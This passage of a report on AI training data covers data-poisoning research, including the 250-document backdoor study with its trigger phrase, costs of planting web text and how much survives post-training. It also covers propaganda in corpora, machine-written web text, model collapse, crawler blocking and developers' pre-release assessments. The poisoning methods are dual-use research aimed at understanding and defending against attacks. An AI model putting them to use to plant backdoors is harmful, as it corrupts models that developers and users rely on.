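Adding good examples avoids that difficulty and has the best results so far, but it puts more machine-written text into the corpus. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* warns that capable models may recognise the documents as fabricated. They might then identify with a different stock character, the rebel who discovers that his makers built him a false world, as in *The Matrix*. Its author admits this is speculation. One reply cites a study in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what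 models learned from it. Both sides favour telling the model what the documents are for, which would take very little effort.

The third option is for developers to label accounts of AI as showing good or bad conduct, and train the model to steer away from the bad. Transformer reports that filtering works only if it catches roughly 90% of the problem text, whereas a model trained on labelled text can learn to recognise bad examples that nobody labelled. Maini and colleagues similarly marked harmful passages, which made models comply less often with harmful requests.

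Filtering becomes more contentious when the text is public criticism. A filter for "negative" writing about AI could remove safety research and news coverage along with science fiction. The resulting model would be a poor source on what critics say about the company that made it, and the company would have a commercial reason to define "negative" broadly. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* predicts that people will use the theory as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against those who warn about AI, blaming the danger on their warnings.

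AI Futures Project replies that if the effect proves serious, companies should clean their data instead of asking the public to keep quiet. Critics could then still publish, but the model would not learn what they wrote. Tice and colleagues' results suggest a better option, which is to add good examples and keep the criticism. A model trained with text about AI removed and good examples added scored about the same as one trained with only the good examples added. On this evidence, a developer who adds good examples gains little by also removing the criticism.

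## How the web itself is changing

The web changes between one model's data collection and the next, partly because of earlier models. Some people now publish text hoping that a model will learn from it, and many more publish text that a model wrote. The owners of a growing number of sites have also told AI crawlers not to access them.

### What it costs to plant text

Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, to change how the resulting model behaves. Most early research assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and then measured the damage. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* whether an outsider could alter the data, and how much it would cost.

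"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examines ten collections of images, most of them with captions. Their publishers distribute lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately, so whoever controls an address on the day of the download decides what the user gets. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Builders of text corpora usually publish the text itself, so an attacker can't change what users download by taking over a web address.

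Developers get Wikipedia's text from regular snapshots, so a malicious edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts the edit minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues did not poison anything themselves. They looked for signs that anyone else had exploited the image collections this way and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the ten collections added a check that shows whether a file has changed since its address was listed.

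### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the corpus. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share, the work would grow with the corpus. At 0.1%, poisoning a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion tokens of planted text.

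Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally the rest of the time. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the documents' smaller share of their training data.

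Producing gibberish is much less harmful than lying or helping criminals. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to introduce. The team did not test whether the gibberish would persist after post-training. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behaviour.

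Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past a crawler and a developer's filters, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. This may not be very hard, since an estimate they cite from the 2023 work found that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

### Whether planted text survives

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comments on other people's pages would reach a corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of about 180,000 pages from Common Crawl. They then simulated the rest on their own computers, replacing real comments with planted ones. The program that extracts text from page code kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained one passed the filters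 for Dolma 3, a recent open corpus. The estimated chance of success is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus. The true number is probably higher, because the calculation counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, and many sites have spam defences that the researchers could not see in the archived pages.

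They also tested whether training on such comments changes a model, using planted text that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When planted text made up 0.1% of its training tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the praised company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. After post-training on clean data, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect through post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

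That result may not hold for other behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful behaviour planted in pretraining could survive ordinary post-training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that it became more reliable as the models grew. In the main experiments, the planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens, so the study did not show that 250 documents would be enough. The two studies found opposite trends with model size. Perhaps post-training conversations easily override a general preference between companies but have little effect on a behaviour that appears only in one unusual situation.

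None of this work shows that anyone has poisoned a released model. Developers could lower the risk by removing comments before training, or by comparing successive crawls of the same page and checking any new text. Removing comments would also take out ordinary conversation, which educational filters already tend to discard.

Graf and colleagues point out that comment spam and coordinated bot networks existed before chatbots. But popular models have given manipulators a new reason to plant text, because a single model can repeat a claim to millions of users.

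### Propaganda in the training data

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. Some researchers call this "LLM grooming" because they think the propaganda is written for language models. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, says the network is "almost certainly intended" to influence these models.

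Its main evidence is that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The increase is large, but a single monthly crawl holds more than 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would be only about one page in 50,000. The network also gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. Ordinary websites do this too, to help search engines, so the directory is weak evidence that the network's pages are written for models.

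DFRLab could not properly test whether a model had learned the network's articles. The model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text from before 2024, and most of the articles are newer. However, it got the model to reproduce, almost word for word, a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The result shows that propaganda can get into a model, but RT writes for human readers, so it doesn't show whether the network's articles get in too.

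Other campaigns had less success. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab found no trace of them in Llama. Most pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, load their text with a script that Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive holds empty pages. Glassbridge was therefore probably not designed mainly to reach models.

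The best evidence that grooming has not succeeded comes from chatbots' answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers repeated a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported a month earlier that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims 33% of the time. The researchers object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, chose obscure ones, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

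Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers attribute them to data voids, which are topics with so little good information that a search turns up whatever exists. This explanation does not rule out deliberate manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids.

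The chatbots in the test could search the web, so their answers are poor evidence about pretraining. A company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a site as soon as it learns about the site, but text from the site may remain in a model's parameters until the company trains a new model. The Pravda network's presence in the archive is well documented and its intention to influence models is plausible, but its effect on pretrained models is not yet known.

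The evidence is much stronger for state media written without models in mind. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found that 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, shared long passages with these articles. This is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the search term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked official sites would have missed most of them.

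To test the effect of such text, the team further trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the resulting model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer commercial models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the original study. This may be only because newer models memorise more of their training data in general.

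Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. Governments controlled their media to shape public opinion long before chatbots existed, and what those media published ended up in the archive. The releases may still have a long-term effect, because a government that learns that its media can change a foreign chatbot's answers has a reason to publish more.

### How much of the web is machine-written

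AI-written text is much more clearly a consequence of releasing models. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues measured its growth in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), a Pew Research Center analysis published in August. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, and ran the text through Open Pangram, which looks for patterns typical of AI writing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

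The two figures differ because a crawl picks up plenty of text that people wrote years ago. They are consistent if a little under a third of the pages date from after ChatGPT's release.

The 35% figure is the less certain of the two. Only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Pew Research Center cautions that dated pages are not a random selection. A blog, for example, is probably more likely to have a date than a shop's product page. But Pew also cites a separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

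The detector gives each page a score from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and Pew counted pages that scored at least 0.2. The count includes pages that someone wrote and then had a chatbot edit heavily, so "AI-written" is a loose description of the result. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of these were probably mistakes. If it makes mistakes at the same rate today, they account for no more than about one of the ten percentage points.

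Pew checked more than 62,000 pages with a second, commercial detector from the same company, and the two agreed on 96%. Both classify most pages as human-written, so they would agree on about 90% by chance. The detectors are therefore much better at tracking the trend than at judging a particular page.

The growth is uneven. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses and 5% on .org, but only about 1% on .edu and .gov, which is no more than its apparent error rate. Some words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament", have more than doubled in frequency on newly published pages since 2023. People may have picked up some of them from chatbots, so the words alone do not prove that a machine wrote a page.

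The web contained machine-written text before chatbots, such as the machine-translated patents in C4. But the rise in such text began when ChatGPT came out and has continued since, and no other cause would easily explain it. Pew's data cannot show how many of these pages would have existed anyway, written entirely by people.

The data also don't show how much AI writing ends up in training corpora, because Pew sampled the archive before any developer had filtered it. Filters remove a lot of spam, some of which is machine-written, but the best-performing filter in the DataComp-LM experiments was trained partly on machine-written answers as examples of what to keep, so it might well favour a chatbot's tidy explanations over messier ones written by people.

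### Model collapse

As more web text comes from models, new models learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on such output, and rare material tends to disappear first.

Suppose that one page in a corpus of 100 is about a rare disease, and that a model learns these proportions perfectly. The developer uses it to generate 100 new pages and trains the next model on those alone. Each new page has a 1% chance of being about the disease, so the chance that none of them is comes to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model has no training data about the disease and won't generate pages about it. The new pages may instead include two or three about the disease, but the topic could still be lost in a later generation. It has a 53% chance of being gone after two generations and a chance of more than 80%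 after ten. A topic that fills half the corpus is very unlikely to disappear so quickly. Real models also make mistakes, which later models learn from their output.

If the developer instead keeps the original 100 pages and adds the 100 new ones, the disease may become a rarer topic for a while, but it can't disappear from the corpus. Even if none of the new pages is about the disease, one page in 200 still is, and the next batch has a 39% chance of including the topic.

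In experiments, models trained on other models' output have degraded either severely or only slightly. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

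Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. Small language models trained on simple stories deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when the researchers kept everything. They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each generation replaces the data, the error that comes from fitting a limited sample grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulate, the sample added in generation n is only 1/n of the total and contributes about 1/n² as much error. The total, relative to the first model's error, is then

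1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The web is much closer to the second case. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, and developers combine many of them. People also keep writing new pages and choose which machine-written ones to publish, whereas the collapse experiments fed a model's output straight back into training. A general collapse caused by web text therefore looks unlikely.

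A narrower loss is more plausible. Old archives don't cover events since 2022, so a model can learn about them only from recent pages, which are the most likely to be machine-written. Small languages may also be more exposed than English, because they have less human writing to balance the machine-written text. Pew's sample included only English pages, so it doesn't measure this.

### Who is blocking AI crawlers

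Site owners can object to AI training in their robots.txt files or terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented a rapid increase in both kinds of restriction. By then, robots.txt files restricted about 5% of the text in C4 and terms of service restricted 45%, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). Terms of service are written for people and crawlers cannot follow them automatically, so the 45% figure reflects the extent of owners' objections rather than how much text crawlers skip.

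Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They found that 10.6% completely blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, while only 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Popular sites were more likely to block GPTBot, with 25.2% of the top thousand doing so. More than 14% of sites about news, politics and entertainment blocked it, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Shops usually want chatbots to have information about their products, whereas newspapers may lose readers to chatbots trained on their articles.

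Of 3,668 news outlets, 34.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate varied greatly with the outlets' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news sources.

| Rating of outlet | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

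These ratings involve judgement, but the result was similar when sites were classified using earlier data on which ones registered Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. Of the sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side.

The timing suggests most of this blocking is a reaction to AI training. Blocking of GPTBot rose after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that site owners could refuse it, while blocking of Google's search crawler stayed flat. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, only about 3% of the politically rated sites blocked Common Crawl, and partisan sites were as likely to block it as balanced ones.

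Owners object both to the unpaid use of their work and to chatbots that compete with it, so a company that trained models without releasing them might have met some of the same resistance. Some publishers may also block crawlers to bargain for payment. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* let in OpenAI's crawlers after signing licensing deals but blocked others.

Robots.txt works only if crawlers obey it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies that found the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Blocked text may still reach a model in other ways. Some sites block GPTBot but allow the separate crawler that fetches a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it. If a company then trains on its users' conversations, text from those pages could be in the training data.

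### What the blocks do to a corpus

Fan and colleagues found that leaving out sites that objected barely changed a small model's general test scores, but those scores do not show whose reporting the model learned from. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the mix of sources in FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 crawls. The share of tokens from news outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from partisan sites rose. Their figures for the growth of partisan text range from 12% to 55%, depending on the classification and the period, so the finding that it grew is more reliable than any estimate of how much.

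They do not claim that blocking caused the change. Publishers may have put more articles behind paywalls, and partisan sites may have published more. High-quality news was a tiny part of the corpus to begin with. Its decline probably matters little for a model's English or mathematics, but much more for its knowledge of recent politics.

The loss of educational text is harder to see. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from popular sites, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now block Common Crawl. Yet the share of FineWeb classified as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. New material has evidently replaced what Common Crawl lost, at least by the standard of a classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings. Some of the new material may be machine-written, since chatbots produce explanatory prose most easily, but the researchers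 did not test for that.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust their sampling to make up for the sites that have withdrawn. GPT-3's developers did something similar when they trained on Wikipedia about three times. Adjusting the sampling can restore the balance between kinds of sources, but it cannot supply reporting that the crawler never collected. A developer needs the publisher's permission to use that reporting, and a large company can buy permission more easily than a university or a small open project.

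## What developers assessed before release

Developers studied their models before release, sometimes for months, and published some of their findings. Whether this counts as analysing the impact depends on what the studies could have found and whether they could have changed the decision to release.

### Testing a model and assessing its impact

An impact assessment is a study of how a product is likely to affect people and institutions. It takes place before a decision and has the power to change it. People often confuse it with other kinds of pre-release work by developers. Suppose a company plans to offer schools a free homework assistant built on a model trained on web text. The table gives examples of what each kind of work might find.

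| Kind of work | What the company does | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests how the model behaves | The model gets one biography question in ten wrong and gives lower marks to essays in African American English |
| System card | Publishes its evaluations and safeguards | Nothing new, but teachers can see which tests the company ran |
| Catastrophic-risk framework | Tests for a few extreme dangers against thresholds set in advance | The model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon |
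| Privacy assessment | Traces personal data from collection to output | The corpus includes pupils' old forum posts, and nobody has decided how long to keep them |
| Impact assessment | Studies the schools, pupils and others whom the product would affect | Teachers can no longer tell who wrote an essay, so the company delays the launch while schools change how they set work |

The company could do everything in the first four rows well and still miss the problem with homework, because a model that writes a good essay is working as its developers intended, and a test would detect no fault. An impact assessment would normally include evaluations but would also need evidence about schools.

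Reuel and colleagues compare evaluations to standardised tests and assessments to essay exams. Fixed questions make it easy to compare models, while open-ended inquiry is more likely to find a problem that nobody had listed. It also matters whether a study can change the release decision. If a company has already promised schools a launch date that it won't move, its study may be good research but will have little influence.

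### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the three larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

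During that time, OpenAI watched online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found no evidence that anyone on these forums had misused GPT-2. Some people had discussed doing so, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted their interest. Government-backed groups seldom discuss their plans in public, so this method could reveal little about them.

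OpenAI also gave four universities and research centres access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether the stories were credible. Stories from the 355-million-parameter model seemed credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger models seemed credible about 75% of the time, statistically similar to real articles. A later experiment without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest models than between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This made releasing the largest model look less risky, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public.

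Other results were less reassuring. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced text fairly consistent with each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that identified the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, but half of the texts in the test were machine-written. If only 1% of a website's articles were machine-written and the detector misclassified 5% of each kind, people would have written about five in every six articles it flagged.

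The research affected how and when OpenAI released GPT-2. The company published its detector, a template for sharing models with researchers, and a document on the model's biases, such as its tendency to associate "criminal" with men. It did not alter the model to remove those biases. OpenAI said it released the full version partly because withholding it would no longer achieve much, since others could build their own from the published description. A group of students had already released a similar model.

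GPT-2's release came closer to having an impact assessment than other early releases did. OpenAI waited for evidence before deciding whether to release the larger models, and could have withheld them if the smaller ones had been seriously misused. But the research dealt mostly with deliberate misuse, detection and bias, and was not designed to study the effects of millions of people using such a model for ordinary purposes. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult, and called for better methods.

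### GPT-3 and the October 2020 workshop

The May 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3 reported, in a section on broader impacts, that OpenAI had continued to watch forums where misuse was discussed and had consulted professional threat analysts about more skilled groups. Since GPT-2's release, OpenAI had found few experiments with misuse, no successful ones, and no visible change in what the skilled groups did. The researchers expected this to change once models became more reliable, because a disinformation bot that wrote nonsense even 1% of the time still needed a person to check its posts.

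They also tested for bias by giving GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and comparing the probabilities of words for men and women. For 83% of 388 occupations, the model was more likely to continue with a word for a man. They summarised the difference as

bias = average over occupations of ln [ p(female word) ÷ p(male word) ],

where zero means no preference. The result was −1.11, so words for men were typically about three times as likely. When the opening described a "competent" detective or banker, the result was −2.14, which makes them more than eight times as likely. "Incompetent" left the figure almost unchanged, at −1.15.

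The tests on race and religion compared the words GPT-3 used when writing about different groups. "Terrorism" was among the ten words it favoured most for Islam. In five of seven models of different sizes, the words associated with Black people had the lowest average sentiment of any racial group. Brown and colleagues cautioned that a passage about slavery would also lower that score, whatever attitude the passage expressed.

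"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". OpenAI therefore knew, and said publicly, that GPT-3 had picked up prejudices from its training text. The paper described its analysis as preliminary and as a way to understand the model's limitations. It did not report any changes to the model or its data in response. However, OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and sold access to it, so it could cut off customers who misused it.

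In October 2020, a few months after the first customers got access to GPT-3, OpenAI researchers met academics from several fields to discuss the model's abilities and its possible effects on society. One participant compared models of this size to particle accelerators, which need large teams with different skills. In this view, some of the team should constantly red-team the model, probing it for bias, security problems and ways to misuse it. The workshop covered broader questions than the GPT-3 paper, but it could only identify subjects for research, and it came too late to affect the decision to offer GPT-3 to customers.

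### Two launches in November 2022

Meta built Galactica to help scientists find and write up knowledge, and trained it on a curated corpus of mostly scientific text. *Galactica* (2022) reports two safety tests of the model. On RealToxicityPrompts, a test by Gehman and colleagues, Galactica produced much less toxic text than other models. It also outperformed them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, though it still did poorly. The researchers inferred that poor data could not be the only reason language models do badly on that test.

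Galactica's most important fault was a different one, and the public found it. Scientists who tried the demonstration found that it could produce confident, properly formatted articles that were wrong, and public complaints led Meta to take it offline after three days. Low toxicity did not prevent this problem. TruthfulQA tested something closer to it, but picking the true answer from a list is much easier than writing a reliable article.

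OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks later, on November 30, as a free "research preview", a label that warned users to expect faults. It published no system card. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) quotes an OpenAI cofounder as saying that the company worried most about factual accuracy, because the model "likes to fabricate things". But other language models were already available, so OpenAI thought ChatGPT would be acceptable if it was better than they were. The cofounder said it seemed "a bit more factual and safe" according to "our limited evaluations", and the company went ahead.

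Doing better than other models is a weak standard for a release, because a company can meet it by being slightly better than a careless competitor. It also doesn't account for how many people will use the product. An error rate that does little harm in a researcher's tool can do a lot when millions of people rely on the answers, and ChatGPT soon had far more users than the models OpenAI had compared it with.

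### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI was already testing GPT-4, a stronger model, when it launched ChatGPT. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to the system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI look for risks during this period, including hate speech, advice on planning attacks and insecure computer code.

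OpenAI changed the model in response to the testing. In the system card's comparison, the released version behaved much more safely in most cases than an early version with few safeguards. However, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "remain brittle in some cases". The card covers neither the model's use of images nor versions that customers had trained further.

OpenAI also searched GPT-4's training data, but to find out how many questions it contained from the exams used to test the model. It published the results for each exam. The data included 39% of the questions in an LSAT, the American law school admission test, but none from the bar exam. GPT-4 correctly answered 84% of the unseen LSAT questions and 64% of those in its training data, so the overlap had evidently not inflated its score. Across all the exams, removing the overlapping questions raised scores about as often as it lowered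 them.

None of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed this kind of overlap adequately, so OpenAI deserves some credit for doing so in 2023. The search also shows that OpenAI could check the corpus for particular kinds of text despite its size. The company could have counted phone numbers or samples of abuse in much the same way, as outsiders have done for open corpora, but the report gives no such counts.

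By 2024, red-teaming had become a larger operation. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI prepared a model that could hold spoken conversations. More than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested successive versions from early March to late June, with progressively more training and safeguards. OpenAI used some of their findings to build repeatable tests and some to create new training data. It also evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for catastrophic risks.

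OpenAI made GPT-4o's text features public in May, about halfway through the four months of testing, and introduced the new voice features later. As with GPT-2, releasing in stages let OpenAI keep testing the part it considered riskier while people used the rest.

### Google's impact assessments for Gemini

Google is unusual in describing some of its work before release as impact assessment. For the first Gemini models, launched in late 2023 and early 2024, a team at Google DeepMind wrote assessments of each model's likely benefits and harms, and an internal council reviewed the assessments. The team drew on published research, outside experts and Google's own safety researchers. A separate group assessed products built on the models, such as the Gemini chatbot, before launch.

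Google considered a wider range of risks for Gemini than a typical set of evaluations covers. Besides abusive content, child safety and stereotypes, it looked at whether people might use the model's ability to interpret images and video for surveillance, and how the model might affect the economy and the environment. Google then designed tests for some of these risks. People outside the development team ran some of the tests on questions the developers had not used, which made it harder to train a model to pass them.

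Google reports that in early tests the models could write unacceptable captions when testers gave them provocative images and questions. Safety training that used only text did not fix this, so the company created examples that combined images and text. It also ran extra tests for business customers and added a notice that chatbot users should check its answers.

The models scored nearly 99% on most of the standard tests for stereotypes, so those tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Google acknowledged that it needed new ways to measure bias. It also found that the models were worse at interpreting images from poorer regions or from outside North America and Europe, and it released the models without solving that problem.

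As Google describes it, this process fits the definition of an impact assessment, because it preceded the launch and informed the decision. Outsiders can't tell how strong it was, because Google published only a summary of the assessments and did not say how long they took. The summary lists economic impact among the subjects considered but gives no finding about it. It is also unclear whether an assessment has ever led Google to cancel or seriously delay a model. Every change Google describes is an improvement to a product it later released.

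### The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT

Regulators can see documents that companies do not publish. Four Canadian privacy regulators, one federal and three provincial, began a joint investigation of ChatGPT in May 2023 and reported in May 2026. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They questioned OpenAI's staff, read its written submissions and ran their own tests.

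One part of their report deals with accountability, a company's responsibility for the personal information it controls. The regulators recognised that OpenAI had appointed a privacy officer, established security procedures and paid for red-teaming. But it had released ChatGPT without establishing how accurate the model's statements about people were or setting a retention policy for the personal information it had collected. The regulators considered both steps necessary before release.

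OpenAI had corrected systemic accuracy problems as people discovered them. It told the regulators that GPT-3.5 was 98% effective at withholding private details such as home addresses, and GPT-4 100%, but gave them no supporting evidence. It had no measure of how often the models would repeat other personal information, such as a rumour about someone. The two percentages also don't measure whether the models get facts right. The regulators cite test results for several other models, whose accuracy on personal information ranged from 15.5% to 70% and averaged 41%.

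OpenAI limited how long it kept some kinds of data. For example, it removed personal identifiers from the user conversations it used for training and kept them for up to three years. But it had no schedule for deleting the raw text it collected from the web, which it stored "as long as necessary to train successive iterations" of its models. Some of that text came from pages that their owners had since corrected or taken down.

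The regulators treated the cofounder's remark about "limited evaluations" as evidence that OpenAI knew of the accuracy problem when it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI did not dispute the remark but argued that the regulators should not rely on it. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without properly mitigating risks "that were known at the time".

The regulators found that OpenAI had done some testing, knew that its model invented facts, and released it before dealing with the consequences for people's personal information. This is in some ways a more serious criticism than the popular charge that nobody analysed the impact, because a company that didn't know about a risk could plead ignorance. The regulators also mentioned "easily foreseeable" social harms beyond privacy. These were outside their remit and they did not investigate them, so the phrase is weak evidence about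 what OpenAI could have foreseen.

### OpenAI's reply and the remedies

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said that it had complied with the law in most respects. During the investigation, it still wrote a formal retention policy, created tests of how accurate its models are about people, and built a program that masks personal details in training data, including the names of private individuals. It also retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It told the regulators that it had used the new measures, including the masking program, to develop the models now behind ChatGPT.

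The company also agreed to explain more clearly, within three months, where its training data came from, and to warn people using ChatGPT without an account that it might train on their chats. Within six months, or by November 2026, it was to make the personal data that users download easier to read. It also agreed to confirm that it had strong controls on old datasets and to test a safeguard for the children of public figures. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

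These commitments fall short of what the regulators had recommended. They had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums. OpenAI relied on masking the information instead. The regulators had also recommended an assessment of how accurate ChatGPT generally is about people, and more prominent warnings to users. OpenAI instead committed to adding a link in a blog post to an article about ChatGPT's accuracy.

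The regulators reached different conclusions, partly because they apply different laws. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the federal regulator, considered the whole matter conditionally resolved. Its counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta did not, because OpenAI had no consent to use personal information from the web and, in their view, could not obtain it. Quebec's regulator accepted the remedies on accountability but not those on consent and retention. The investigation took three years, so its remedies could affect only the successors of the models it examined.

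Italy's data protection authority had earlier fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's handling of personal data. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### What release reports contain

The cases so far come from a few large companies. To find a general pattern, Reuel and colleagues scored the reports that developers published with 186 models from 2018 to 2025. On each of seven subjects, a report got 0 if it did not mention the subject, 1 for a vague statement, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. The table gives the share of reports that scored above 0 on each subject.

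| Subject | Reports that covered it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |
| Financial costs | 46% |
| Environmental costs | 41% |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% |
| Privacy | 17% |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% |

On average, developers scored 0.77, while outside researchers who evaluated the same kinds of impact scored 2.64. The comparison exaggerates the difference because a developer that said nothing about a subject scored 0, while outsiders who had not studied that subject were not counted. The outside papers had also passed peer review, which tends to require details of method.

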